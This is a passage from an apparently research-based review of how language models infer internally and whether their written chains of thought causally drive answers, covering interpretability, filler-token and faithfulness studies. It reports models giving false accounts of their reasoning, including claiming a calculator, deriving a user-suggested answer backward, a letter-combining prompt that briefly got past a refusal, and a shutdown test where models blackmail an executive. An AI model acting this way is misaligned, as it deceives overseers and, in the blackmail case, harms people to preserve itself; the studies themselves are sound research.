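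To add 36 and 59, one part of Claude's network estimated that the sum was near 92, while another computed that it ended in 5, because 6 + 9 = 15. Together, these gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, Claude described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the graph contained no such procedure. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

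The model's answer depended on both numbers and combined two partial results, so its false explanation doesn't show that it failed to infer the answer. The model also used the same operation outside arithmetic problems. Its feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 helped it predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* from the journal's founding date. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

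The network doesn't always form the intermediate result that a person would expect. In one test, researchers asked Claude to combine the first letters of four words, which spelled "bomb", and explain how to make one. In the graph, features for the separate letters each raised the score of "BOMB", but the network had not combined them into a representation of a bomb. Claude wrote the word and began the explanation before it identified the request as harmful and refused. When Claude wrote rhyming couplets, by contrast, features for a possible final word such as "rabbit" were often active before the second line began. The researchers inserted features for a different final word in 25 poems, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time.

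Lindsey and colleagues also compared written steps with internal ones. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it using the square root of 64. In another problem it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it didn't have one, and the graph contained no sign of a calculation.

In a third prompt, the user said they had worked out the final answer and got 4. The next step after finding the cosine was to multiply it by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 and reported that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the chain of thought changed to reach the new one. In its written steps, the model therefore presented a conclusion taken from the prompt as the result of a calculation.

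Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, so they show that these processes exist but not how common they are. The method also takes attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to the user's answer. Even in the successful cases, the graphs capture only a small part of what the network does.

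### Words that the model could say

An attribution graph covers one prompt. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a common form in which a network might hold intermediate results for many different tasks. The Anthropic study, published in July 2026, starts from words that a model is ready to say but may never write. To find them, the researchers measured how a small change to the activations at a given layer would affect the network's final activations, at the same position and later ones. They averaged this effect over positions in 1,000 prompts:

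J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h)

Here h stands for the activations at the chosen layer and h_final for those after the last layer. To find which words a set of activations makes the model more likely to say, the researchers multiply the activations by J and convert the result into token scores. They call this method the Jacobian lens. It works in earlier layers than the logit lens does because it allows for differences in how layers represent information. The averaging separates the model's general readiness to say a word from the role that the word plays in one prompt. Usually only a few words are strongly active at once, and the researchers use the term "J-space" for the activations that such small sets of words can describe.

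In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists whom Anthropic invited to comment, describe an experiment in which Claude had to compute 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence. The J-space contained 9 and then 7, although the model wrote neither number.

Other experiments tested whether such words affect the answer. The researchers measured how strongly the activations pointed towards each of two words, then swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. They swapped "Spanish" and "French" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was reading a Spanish passage. When asked about the passage, the model said it was in French. It also gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" as the word for hello, and the franc instead of the peseta as the currency before the euro. But when it only had to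 continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish.

One change therefore led to several different answers, each appropriate to its question. A direct push towards the word "French" would not explain why the model named the franc. In a similar example from Anthropic's summary of the study, the model can use an active "France" to find the country's capital, currency or continent.

When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the strongest contents of the J-space, the model still wrote fluently, recalled simple facts and did much of what they call automatic inference, but it did worse on tasks that needed flexible reasoning. Some inference must therefore take place outside the J-space, or at least outside the part they suppressed.

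Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the theory that inspired the study. The theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. They call the discovery a landmark but point out differences from the brain. People can hold about three or four items in mind, whereas the J-space seemed to hold about 25 concepts. The brain also sustains a thought through feedback loops, which a single forward pass lacks. The first version of the study also had not shown that information enters the J-space in the abrupt, all-or-nothing way that marks conscious access in people. The Anthropic researchers later found that the 25 or so words amounted to about six coherent ideas, and that the J-space quickly settled on one interpretation of ambiguous evidence.

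These criticisms are mainly about consciousness. The limits of the lens matter more for the question of inference. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it could easily miss an intermediate result that has no one-token name. Its readings are also mostly noise in the first third of the network. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude, but Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, has replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains the method and reproduces a small example on another open model.

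### What replacing the bridge entity proves

When researchers replace Texas with California in the model's activations and the model answers "Sacramento", this is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step. The prompt still says Dallas, so a model with only a direct link from Dallas to Austin should still answer "Austin". General damage to the network would be unlikely to produce the capital of the inserted state. Finding Texas in the activations would be much weaker evidence, because the word "Dallas" might activate Texas without the answer depending on it.

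The swap doesn't show how much the model normally relies on the bridge entity. In the unaltered network, the shortcut and the two-step route both lead to Austin, and a strong enough intervention could make the two-step route determine the answer even if it usually contributes little. Some of the interventions were unnaturally strong. Replacing opposites with synonyms took six times the normal level of activation, and inserting places other than US states into the Dallas prompt took more activation than inserting another state.

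It is also unclear how the network performs the second step. The California features might raise the scores of many words connected with California, while the features for naming a capital raise the scores of many capitals. "Sacramento" would then score highest because it belongs to both groups. This process depends on both parts of the question, but it might fail when several candidates fit equally well. For example, a man's mother and grandmother are both women in his family, so the model couldn't reliably use this kind of overlap to identify which of them a question was about.

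Retrieving one fact and then another counts as inference under the working definition, as long as the first result determines what the model looks up next, though supporters of the retrieval account could call this mere retrieval. A successful swap shows this dependence, which retrieval of a single stored answer can't explain. But it doesn't show that the process is general, and the two-hop curse and the poor results on longer chains are evidence that it often isn't.

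When a model gets a question wrong, inserting the bridge entity could help show which step failed. If the answer becomes correct, the first step was probably at fault; otherwise, the second more likely was. Biran and colleagues' results suggest that the second step often fails. Even when the models answered incorrectly, the bridge entity was readable at the end of the first item in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model.

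## What extra tokens add to a model's computation

When a model answers a two-step question immediately, the second look-up often comes too late in the network. Writing down the result of the first step gets around this, but it also gives the network more positions at which to compute, regardless of what the tokens mean. So better answers after a chain of thought don't by themselves show that its content matters. To separate the two effects, researchers have worked out mathematically what a network can do without a meaningful chain, and have replaced the steps with meaningless tokens.

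### A problem that needs successive steps

Suppose five objects, A to E, lie in a row, and a prompt lists swaps: position 1 with 2, then 2 with 5, then 5 with 3. The row changes from ABCDE to BACDE, then BECDA, then BEADC, so A ends up in position 3. Without the first swap, A would end up in position 1. A model that writes out the row after each swap only has to apply one swap at a time to the latest row, however long the list is.

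A model that answers at once has to process the whole list in a fixed number of layers. It could save layers by working in parallel, combining the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, then combining the results in pairs until a single rearrangement is left. A list of 1,000 swaps would take only ten such rounds, which a network with several dozen layers might manage. But the number of rounds still grows with the list, so unless there is a faster method, a long enough list would be too much for any fixed number of layers.

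Computer scientists study how many layers a problem needs using circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates arranged in layers. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Each gate can take any number of inputs, and some gates report whether most of their inputs are 1. In the class NC¹, each gate takes only two inputs, but the number of layers can grow with the logarithm of the input's length, as in the pairing method. Most researchers believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. If it does, tracking five objects is one of them, because every other problem in NC¹ reduces to it.

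*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used this fact to show what written steps add. Its version of the problem asks whether a list of rearrangements returns all five objects to their starting places. A transformer (the standard design for language models) can solve this for lists of every length if it writes one step per rearrangement. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve it for every length in one forward pass.

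The first half of this result covers networks whose internal numbers can become slightly more precise as the input grows. Real models use a fixed precision, such as 16 bits, and for them the limit is stricter and doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture. On long enough inputs, one forward pass of such a network can't determine whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s.

Li and colleagues also prove, more generally, that a transformer can compute one gate of a circuit with each token it writes, so a chain of T tokens can reproduce any circuit with T gates. The network writes down each gate's output and reads it back in at the first layer, so the next computation can use every layer again.

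### How long the chain has to be

Guhao Feng and colleagues (2023) showed that a chain of thought lets transformers solve an arithmetic problem they probably can't solve without one. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) examines more generally how the gain depends on the number of steps.

| Steps for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can solve |
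|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including tracking the five objects |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some power of n |

The positive results in the last two rows assume idealised attention and a slight change to how transformers normally rescale their activations. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem on which a logarithmic number of steps would help. Li and colleagues explain that so short a chain adds little because a circuit could try every possible chain in parallel. If each step is one of two tokens, for example, ten steps allow only 1,024 chains.

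According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results still place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰. Other researchers have calculated the minimum chain length transformers need for various common algorithmic problems.

These theorems concern what some choice of weights could do on inputs of every length. They don't show that training would find those weights, or that ordinary questions are long enough for the limit to matter. Li and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on lists of rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. Models that wrote the order of the objects after each rearrangement did well.

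The written rows also give a model more information during training, which could have explained the difference. To check this, the researchers trained other models to predict the same intermediate rows without reading them back as input. Those models still couldn't solve the task. They did well at adding lists of numbers of moderate length and keeping the remainder after division by 7, which a shallow circuit can do. So the models needed to read their steps back on the kind of task for which the theory predicts that need.

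### More positions are not more steps

Replacing the written rows with dots would leave the model with the same number of tokens but fewer successive operations. A written row such as BACDE carries a result from the network's last layer back to its first. Dots can't do this, because the next token will be a dot whatever the last layer computes. At a dot, the tenth layer can still read what the ninth layer computed at earlier positions, so the dots do add parallel computation.

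*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a theorem about existing models, regardless of their training. The paper defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit with a fixed number of layers can reach. If an experimenter replaces a model's chain of thought with text that doesn't depend on the chain's content, such as dots or a copy of the question, the model's accuracy can't exceed that ceiling.

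For one version of the five-object problem, the ceiling on accuracy for long lists without written steps is chance, again if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. This version uses only the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce, so a random guess is right once in 60 times. He and colleagues trained small transformers on lists of 8 to 128 rearrangements. Models that learned to write a step for each rearrangement were always right, but fell to chance when the researchers erased the steps. Models trained without steps were accurate only on short lists and needed more layers for longer ones. Models that wrote fewer steps than there were rearrangements didn't solve the task either.

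On this task, then, the model needs the content of the chain. He and colleagues also erased the chains of open reasoning models on competition and school mathematics, and accuracy dropped by 52 to 82 percentage points. That result is harder to interpret because nobody knows the highest accuracy possible on these problems without the chains. A model trained to answer after a long chain may also do badly without one because the situation is unfamiliar.

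The theorem still allows for dots to help in many cases. Many questions need only a few successive operations, far fewer than the number of layers in a large model, but the model may still get them wrong when it answers immediately. The running example is one of these questions, since getting from 51 to 164 takes four operations.

### Replacing the steps with filler

Early tests found no benefit from filler tokens. Wei and colleagues prompted a model to write dots instead of steps, and it did no better than when it answered directly. Lanham and colleagues got the same result when they replaced chains of thought with full stops. Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman (2024) then showed that small transformers could learn to use dots. Their training had to include chains of thought for the same task, and the steps had to be ones that a network could carry out in parallel. One such task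 is finding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, because each set of three can be checked separately.

Recent large models benefit from extra tokens without such training. In Greenblatt's tests of three-step questions, counting to 300 before the answer raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34%. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Kaley Brauer and colleagues placed dots, numbers or letters of the alphabet between the question and the answer. They used systems of equations with the same form as the running example.

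In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models and 17 kinds of filler, including animal names and the digits of pi. They used the same filler for every question, so it could not contain information about the answer. The table shows their results for Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM-5, and those of Brauer and colleagues for DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.

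| Model | Task | Correct without filler | Correct with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | Systems of equations | 31.1% | 61.0% |
| Kimi K2 | Systems of equations | 18.4% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Adding two recalled numbers | 21.1% | 24.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Arithmetic with five to seven nested operations | 45.8% | 57.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Multiplying four-digit numbers | 71.8% | 81.8% |
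| GLM-5 | Multiplying four-digit numbers | 42.2% | 39.2% |

Filler can therefore help a lot, but not on every task or for every model. Baherwani and colleagues report a still larger gain, of 30 points, for Claude Opus 4.6 on nested arithmetic. That figure is unreliable. The model wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of its replies, despite being told not to. The researchers discarded those replies, and the remaining questions were probably easier than average.

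In both studies, filler helped when it came after the question but made little difference before it. We would expect this if the network uses the filler positions to work on the question, because each position can attend only to earlier ones. Baherwani and colleagues also say that filler helps much less than written steps on the same problems, so extra positions alone can't account for most of the gain from a chain of thought on these tasks.

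### What the network computes at the dots

Brauer and colleagues studied how filler affects the internal computation of DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They first measured where the network drew information from just before it answered. Without filler, up to 15.8% of DeepSeek V3's attention from that position went to the question. With filler, only 3% to 4% went directly to the question at the same layer, and 13% to 18% went to the filler. The filler positions attended to the question and to one another, which suggests that information passes from the question through the filler to the answer.

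The logit lens revealed some of this information. When DeepSeek V3 had to add two recalled numbers, the first was readable early in the filler and the second later. Their sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer, but only when the model was right. When it was wrong, the two numbers were usually still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

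For systems of equations, the researchers compared the network's activations in three conditions. With no filler, the model formed the values (in the running example, these would be 51, 102, 81, 243 and 164) in successive layers at a single position. With 25 dots, the values appeared in the same order of layers but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The dots seemed to give the ordinary one-pass computation more room, as the theory would predict, instead of turning it into a step-by-step derivation. The comparison rests on average patterns for one task, and Brauer and colleagues don't claim that it proves the two processes are different.

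To test whether the answer depended on what was at the dots, they used a form of activation patching. A language model stores certain activations for each position so that later positions can attend to them. They copied these stored activations, at the dots only, from one run to another. In the running example, this is like copying the activations at the dots from a run where da = 99 into a run where da = 81. If the answer depended entirely on the value at the dots, it would change from 164 to 218.

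Across 409 pairs of problems, the transplant changed the model's answer 34.7% of the time, but changed it to the other problem's answer only 6.4% of the time. That figure was 13% when the model had to add a recalled fact to a given number, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93. The transplant usually made the other problem's answer more likely, but not the most likely. In the equations task, that answer typically rose from 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of tokens.

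So the dots carried information about the particular problem, and this information affected the answer. General damage to the network would not have pushed the other problem's answer so far up the ranking. But this is much weaker evidence that the model uses intermediate results than the experiment that replaced Texas with California, after which the model named Sacramento. One reason may be that the model could still read the original numbers in the prompt, which conflicted with the transplanted ones.

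Brauer and colleagues also tested whether the location of a value mattered. In the task with two recalled numbers, transplanting only the 12 positions where the first number was most readable had 93% of the effect of transplanting all the filler. Transplanting the other 41 positions had little effect.

### Filler can help without any computation about the question

In some of Baherwani and colleagues' experiments, filler tokens improved accuracy even when the model couldn't use them to work on the problem. Qwen3-235B correctly multiplied 57.3% of pairs of four-digit numbers without filler and 60.9% with counting tokens as filler. The researchers then blocked the counting tokens from attending to anything before them, so the model couldn't use those positions to work on the multiplication. Accuracy was still 60.7%, so almost all of the small gain remained. The researchers suggest that filler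 may sometimes help by changing the answer's position or how the model distributes its attention.

The kind of filler mattered too. With no worked examples in the prompt, random numbers and the digits of pi made Qwen3-235B less accurate, but with ten examples they made it more accurate. Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy fell from 90.6% to almost zero when the filler was a list of animals, because it stopped giving short answers. If only the amount of computation mattered, all fillers of the same length should have worked about equally well. Filler tokens also act as cues that can change what the model does next, so they don't cleanly measure the value of computation alone.

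On a different task, counting the variables in a piece of code, Qwen3-235B did seem to use the filler to work on the question itself. Animal names helped more as filler than Fibonacci numbers. In the second half of the network, a probe could read the right answer from the activations on the animal names up to 70% of the time, compared with about 55% for the Fibonacci numbers.

### Reasoning traces from the wrong maze

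Dots look nothing like reasoning. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, used steps that look right but belong to a different problem. Each problem is a maze on a grid of 30 by 30 cells, and the model has to write a path from the start to the goal. A standard search algorithm called A* solves such mazes by repeatedly exploring the most promising cell, the one with the lowest value of f:

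f = g + h

Here g is the number of moves from the start to the cell, and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance from the cell to the goal. If the start is at column 1, row 3, and the goal is at column 2, row 5, the start has g = 0 and h = 1 + 2 = 3. A trace lists each cell that A* considers or explores during the search, with its values of g and h.

The researchers trained versions of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes. A smaller vocabulary reduced the models to about 380 million parameters. Some models were trained on only the correct paths, and others learned to write the A* trace and then the path. A third group was trained on shuffled traces, so each maze came with its own correct path but the trace of an unrelated maze. The researchers also wrote a program to replay a model's trace and reject it at the first illegal step, such as exploring a wall.

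The table covers two kinds of training maze, one with branching corridors and no loops and the other with randomly placed walls. The last column shows how the models did on caves carved by a random walk, which none of them had seen in training.

| Training mazes | Traces in training | Correct paths on the same kind of maze | Share of these with a valid trace | Correct paths in caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
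| Corridors | None | 10.0% | | 0.1% |
| Corridors | Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% | 0.0% |
| Corridors | Swapped | 83.3% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 89.1% | 0.0% | 95.4% |

Models trained on traces from the wrong maze did at least as well as those trained on correct traces, and sometimes much better, although none of their correct paths followed a valid trace. Training on traces clearly helped, because the model trained on corridor paths alone was right only 10% of the time, but the benefit didn't come from the traces recording a search of the maze being solved.

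It is less clear what the models did instead. A swapped trace still shows what a search looks like and how coordinates work, which may make training easier. It also gives the network thousands of extra positions before it starts on the path. Comparing these models with ones trained to write the same number of dots would help separate the two explanations. The models also write the path one move at a time, so they can build on earlier moves even without a useful trace. A long list of swaps with a single answer is therefore a better test than a maze of whether a model needs its written steps.

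Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces in a smaller training set of 50,000 mazes. As the share of swapped traces rose, accuracy first fell and then recovered. They conclude that traces need to be consistent rather than correct. The fall is also a sign that models trained mostly on correct traces relied on them, since otherwise a few wrong traces would not have lowered accuracy.

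They then trained the models further by reinforcement learning. For the model trained on correct traces of mazes with random walls, accuracy on such mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On corridor mazes, the equivalent model also improved, but almost all its traces stayed valid. Training for better answers therefore sometimes makes the written steps less accurate.

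The validity test is also strict, because a single illegal step invalidates the whole trace, and traces often run to thousands of tokens. A model could make one mistake late in the search and still take most of its path from the trace, so an invalid trace followed by a correct path doesn't show that the model ignored the trace.

### Trace length and problem difficulty

Mazes allow a direct check of the common assumption that a longer chain of thought is a sign that a model is working harder on a harder problem. The length of the correct A* trace measures how much searching a maze requires. Across all their test mazes, Valmeekam and colleagues found almost no linear correlation between this length and the length of the traces written by the model trained on corridors (0.008, where 1 is perfect).

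On corridor mazes like those in its training data, though, harder mazes did get longer traces. When the researchers ranked the mazes by both lengths, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.02 on mazes with random walls. They also gave the model 100 grids without walls, where finding a path is trivial. It solved only five, and in many cases kept generating text until it reached the 32,000-token limit.

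Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that trace length depends more on how unfamiliar a problem is than on how much computation it needs, which fits their results outside the training distribution. Within the training distribution, the model did adjust trace length to the difficulty of the maze, but it may have learned how long traces for such mazes usually are. Either way, a longer trace alone is poor evidence that a model is doing more inference.

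### Whether this applies to models trained on meaningful steps

A model trained on swapped traces has to learn to find its answer without using their content, like the models that Kambhampati's group trained on incorrect steps. A model trained on correct traces can learn to copy its path from the trace, and the experiment with swapped traces doesn't rule out that it does.

The maze results show that meaningful steps aren't necessary for a large gain, so better scores alone don't show that the steps' content matters. Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, which had already gone through ordinary pretraining, and got largely similar results. That makes it less likely that the effect is limited to small networks trained from scratch, but the experiment still tests what models can learn from swapped traces.

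On the five-object task, by contrast, the models that He and colleagues trained learned from correct steps and fell to chance without them, because they had no other way to reach the answer on long lists. Most questions people ask language models probably lie somewhere between the mazes and the long lists of swaps. On such questions a model could use its written steps, its internal computation or both, and we can't tell which from its accuracy.

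## Whether the answer depends on what the written steps say

Researchers test whether a model uses the content of its chain of thought by changing a step and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. In the running example, changing "da = 81" to "da = 82" should change the answer from 164 to 167 if the model relies on its written steps. If the answer is still 164, the model may not have used the step, or it may have detected the error or recalculated da from the numbers in the prompt.

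### Cutting chains short and inserting mistakes

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its chains of thought averaged only four sentences. In one test, called early answering, the researchers cut the chain off after each sentence, asked the model for an answer, and compared it with the model's answer after the complete chain. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the first model continued the chain from there.

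One question stated that 30% of an invented people own a TV and that 24% of these own at least four. The model correctly multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and answered 7.2%. When the 24% in its chain of thought was changed to 20%, the model went on to calculate 6%, which wasn't one of the options, so it chose 4.67%. The altered step changed the answer even though the right number was still in the question.

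The table gives a score for each test, which is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all positions in the chain.

| Questions | Score when the chain is cut | Score when it contains a mistake | Accuracy gained from the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 points |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 points |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 points |
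| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 points |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 points |

The model relied on its written steps much more for algebra than for easy science questions. But how much it relied on them had little to do with how much they improved its accuracy. On the logic questions, the steps often determined the answer but hardly made it more accurate.

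Lanham and colleagues also had a model reword the beginning of each chain. Accuracy stayed about the same, which suggests that it didn't depend on information hidden in the exact wording.

On most tasks, larger models' answers depended less on the chain, and Lanham and colleagues call these models' reasoning less faithful. However, a larger model can answer more of the questions without writing out steps first, and when it does write a chain, the chain may still describe how it reaches its answers.

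These tests can also underestimate how much the answer depends on the written steps. If the model corrects an inserted mistake, the answer stays the same, and so does the score, as if the model had ignored the chain. The model may also recover the altered information from another step. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) attributes the null results of its single-step experiments to this kind of redundancy.

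### Scoring individual steps

Zhao and colleagues designed their True-Thinking Score (TTS) to detect steps that matter even though the chain contains the same information elsewhere. They alter a step by adding small random amounts to its numbers, then use early answering to measure how probable the model's original answer still is. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too:

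necessity effect = P(original answer | earlier steps intact, this step intact) − P(original answer | earlier steps intact, this step altered)

sufficiency effect = P(original answer | earlier steps altered, this step intact) − P(original answer | earlier steps altered, this step altered)

TTS = ½ (|necessity effect| + |sufficiency effect|)

In an invented example, a chain calculates da = 81 and then repeats the calculation as a check. With the earlier steps intact, the probability of the original answer is 0.98 if the check is intact and 0.96 if it is altered. The necessity effect is only 0.02 because the model can use the first calculation. With the earlier steps altered, the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.10, so the sufficiency effect is 0.30. The TTS is (0.02 + 0.30)/2 = 0.16. The check is redundant, but the model still uses it. The formula ignores the sign of each effect because a wrong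 step that misleads the model is still a step it uses.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its TTS is 0.005 or less. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. The decorative steps were mixed in with steps that had a large effect. For a smaller model on AIME problems, only 6.4% of steps had a TTS above 0.3.

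Accuracy on MATH fell only slightly when the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super's chains, but it fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps. The low-scoring steps were therefore mostly dispensable even as a group, so they weren't just substituting for one another. They also trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 chains shortened by deleting low-scoring steps. Its own chains for MATH problems became a third shorter, while its accuracy stayed at 88%.

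Changing a model's activations also seems to change whether it uses a step. Zhao and colleagues took the average difference between the activations at high-scoring and low-scoring steps. They then added this difference at steps where an inserted error hadn't changed the model's correct answer. In a Qwen-based model solving problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, the answer became wrong 55% of the time at the most responsive layer, compared with 4% for a random change of the same size. In a Llama-based model, the figures were 17.6% and 3.5%. The researchers counted any wrong answer, so some may have occurred because the change disrupted the model's computation, not because the model used the inserted error.

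A step with a low score may still have had a purpose. A step that checks earlier work leaves the answer unchanged if it finds no mistake, but it might have changed the answer if there had been one. The test with altered earlier steps only partly accounts for this, because it introduces a particular kind of numerical error.

It is also hard to tell from the text which checking steps affect the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares two that look equally important in a chain for a geometry problem. One raised the probability of the final answer by 0.42, and the other had little effect. Language models trained to spot the important steps did reasonably well on chains with wrong final answers but poorly on those with correct ones.

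### Letting the model write a different continuation

The TTS has another weakness because it relies on early answering. A sentence such as "let's convert the number to decimal first" can lead the model to the right method, but it contains no result, so a model forced to answer immediately afterwards will do no better than before.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoid this problem by letting the model finish. They generate 100 continuations that start just after a sentence and 100 that start just before it, so that the model writes a new sentence in its place. From the second group, they keep only the continuations in which the new sentence has a clearly different meaning. They then compare the final answers:

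importance = sum over answers of p × ln(p/q)

Here p is the fraction of continuations without the original sentence that reach a given answer, and q is the fraction with it. Suppose that 80% of continuations with the sentence reach the right answer, compared with 40% without it, and that the rest all give the same wrong answer. The sentence's importance is then 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38. The importance would be zero if the sentence made no difference to how often each answer came up.

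In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first wrote that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. This is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary, without a leading zero, so the answer is 19. The 13th sentence of its reasoning was a plan to convert the number to decimal and then to binary. Continuations that included this sentence were much more likely to reach 19. Early answering, which makes the model answer immediately after a given sentence, did not reveal this sentence's importance because the model had not yet done the calculation.

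Across 20 chains, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work were the most important by this measure. Calculations mattered less, although they had the largest effect in early answering. These results are compatible because once a model starts to work out da, it will almost always write "da = 81", so removing that line and letting the model continue changes little, even if the answer depends on the number. Resampling therefore identifies the sentences that set the direction of a chain, but it can't rule out that the answer depends on a calculation the model would have written anyway.

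The model generates the continuations itself, so they avoid the unnatural text that an edit can introduce. However, all 20 chains came from one 14-billion-parameter model and ten problems, which were chosen because the model solved them between 25% and 75% of the time. On easier problems, few sentences could have changed the outcome.

### Steps that return and edits that don't fit

When researchers delete an idea from a model's chain of thought, the model may write it again a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the rest of the chain. They counted the attempts this took and compared outcomes with and without the idea.

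They applied the method to a test in which a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him. Their chains sometimes include sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which seem to explain the blackmail. In four reasoning models, such sentences disappeared after about one to four attempts to remove them, and their measured importance was only 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail mattered more. A concern for survival could still influence the models internally, but stating it had little effect on what they did.

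Macar and colleagues also tested whether an experimenter's edits are a good substitute for the model's own text. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, for instance by expressing doubt or considering the consequences. The sentences they wrote by hand or took from other chains had effects close to zero on average. Sentences that the model had produced when they resampled it at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

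Tests with handwritten mistakes may therefore underestimate how much a model relies on its text. But the model's own sentences may have had more effect because they dealt with details of the situation, not just because they sounded natural. The two kinds of sentences also differed less in their effect on the next few lines than in their effect on the outcome. In the blackmail test, handwritten sentences changed the model's immediate plan 64.7% of the time, and its own sentences did so 67.4% of the time. These tests involved decisions about how to act, and edits might work differently in a calculation, where a number means the same thing whoever wrote it.

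In a further experiment, the researchers used 40 exam questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. For each question, they chose a chain that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They removed the hint from the prompt, pasted in the first part of the chain and let the model continue. The more of the chain they pasted in, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. Because the hint was gone, only the pasted text could have had this effect.

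Such a chain can affect the answer even though it doesn't faithfully report where the answer came from. Macar and colleagues call this biased reasoning, in which the hint affects many small choices along the way. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in chains written with a hint. The experiment shows that the text was enough to push the model towards the hinted answer. But when the hint was still in the prompt, it could also have influenced the answer directly.

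### Predicting the new answer in advance

Many of these tests count any change in the answer as evidence that it depends on the written steps, even if the model was merely confused. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, set a stricter standard by working out beforehand which answer an altered step should produce.

Their problems use made-up names and require between two and six look-ups. In a simplified version, the prompt gives three facts: Blick's teacher is Grunkum, Grunkum's neighbour is Tovel, and Pranto's neighbour is Mibbet. The model has to name the neighbour of Blick's teacher. It writes "Step 1: Grunkum" and "Step 2: Tovel". If the experimenters change the first step to "Pranto", a model that uses this step should answer "Mibbet".

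With Qwen3-4B, 88.2% of such edits produced the predicted answer. The researchers also tried activation patching on the same problems. They left "Grunkum" in the text but replaced the activations at that position with those from a run in which the model had written "Pranto". At layer 8, this produced the predicted answer 76.9% of the time, compared with about 11% when they put the same activations at a random position.

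Like the experiment that replaced Texas with California, these results are strong evidence of intermediate use.

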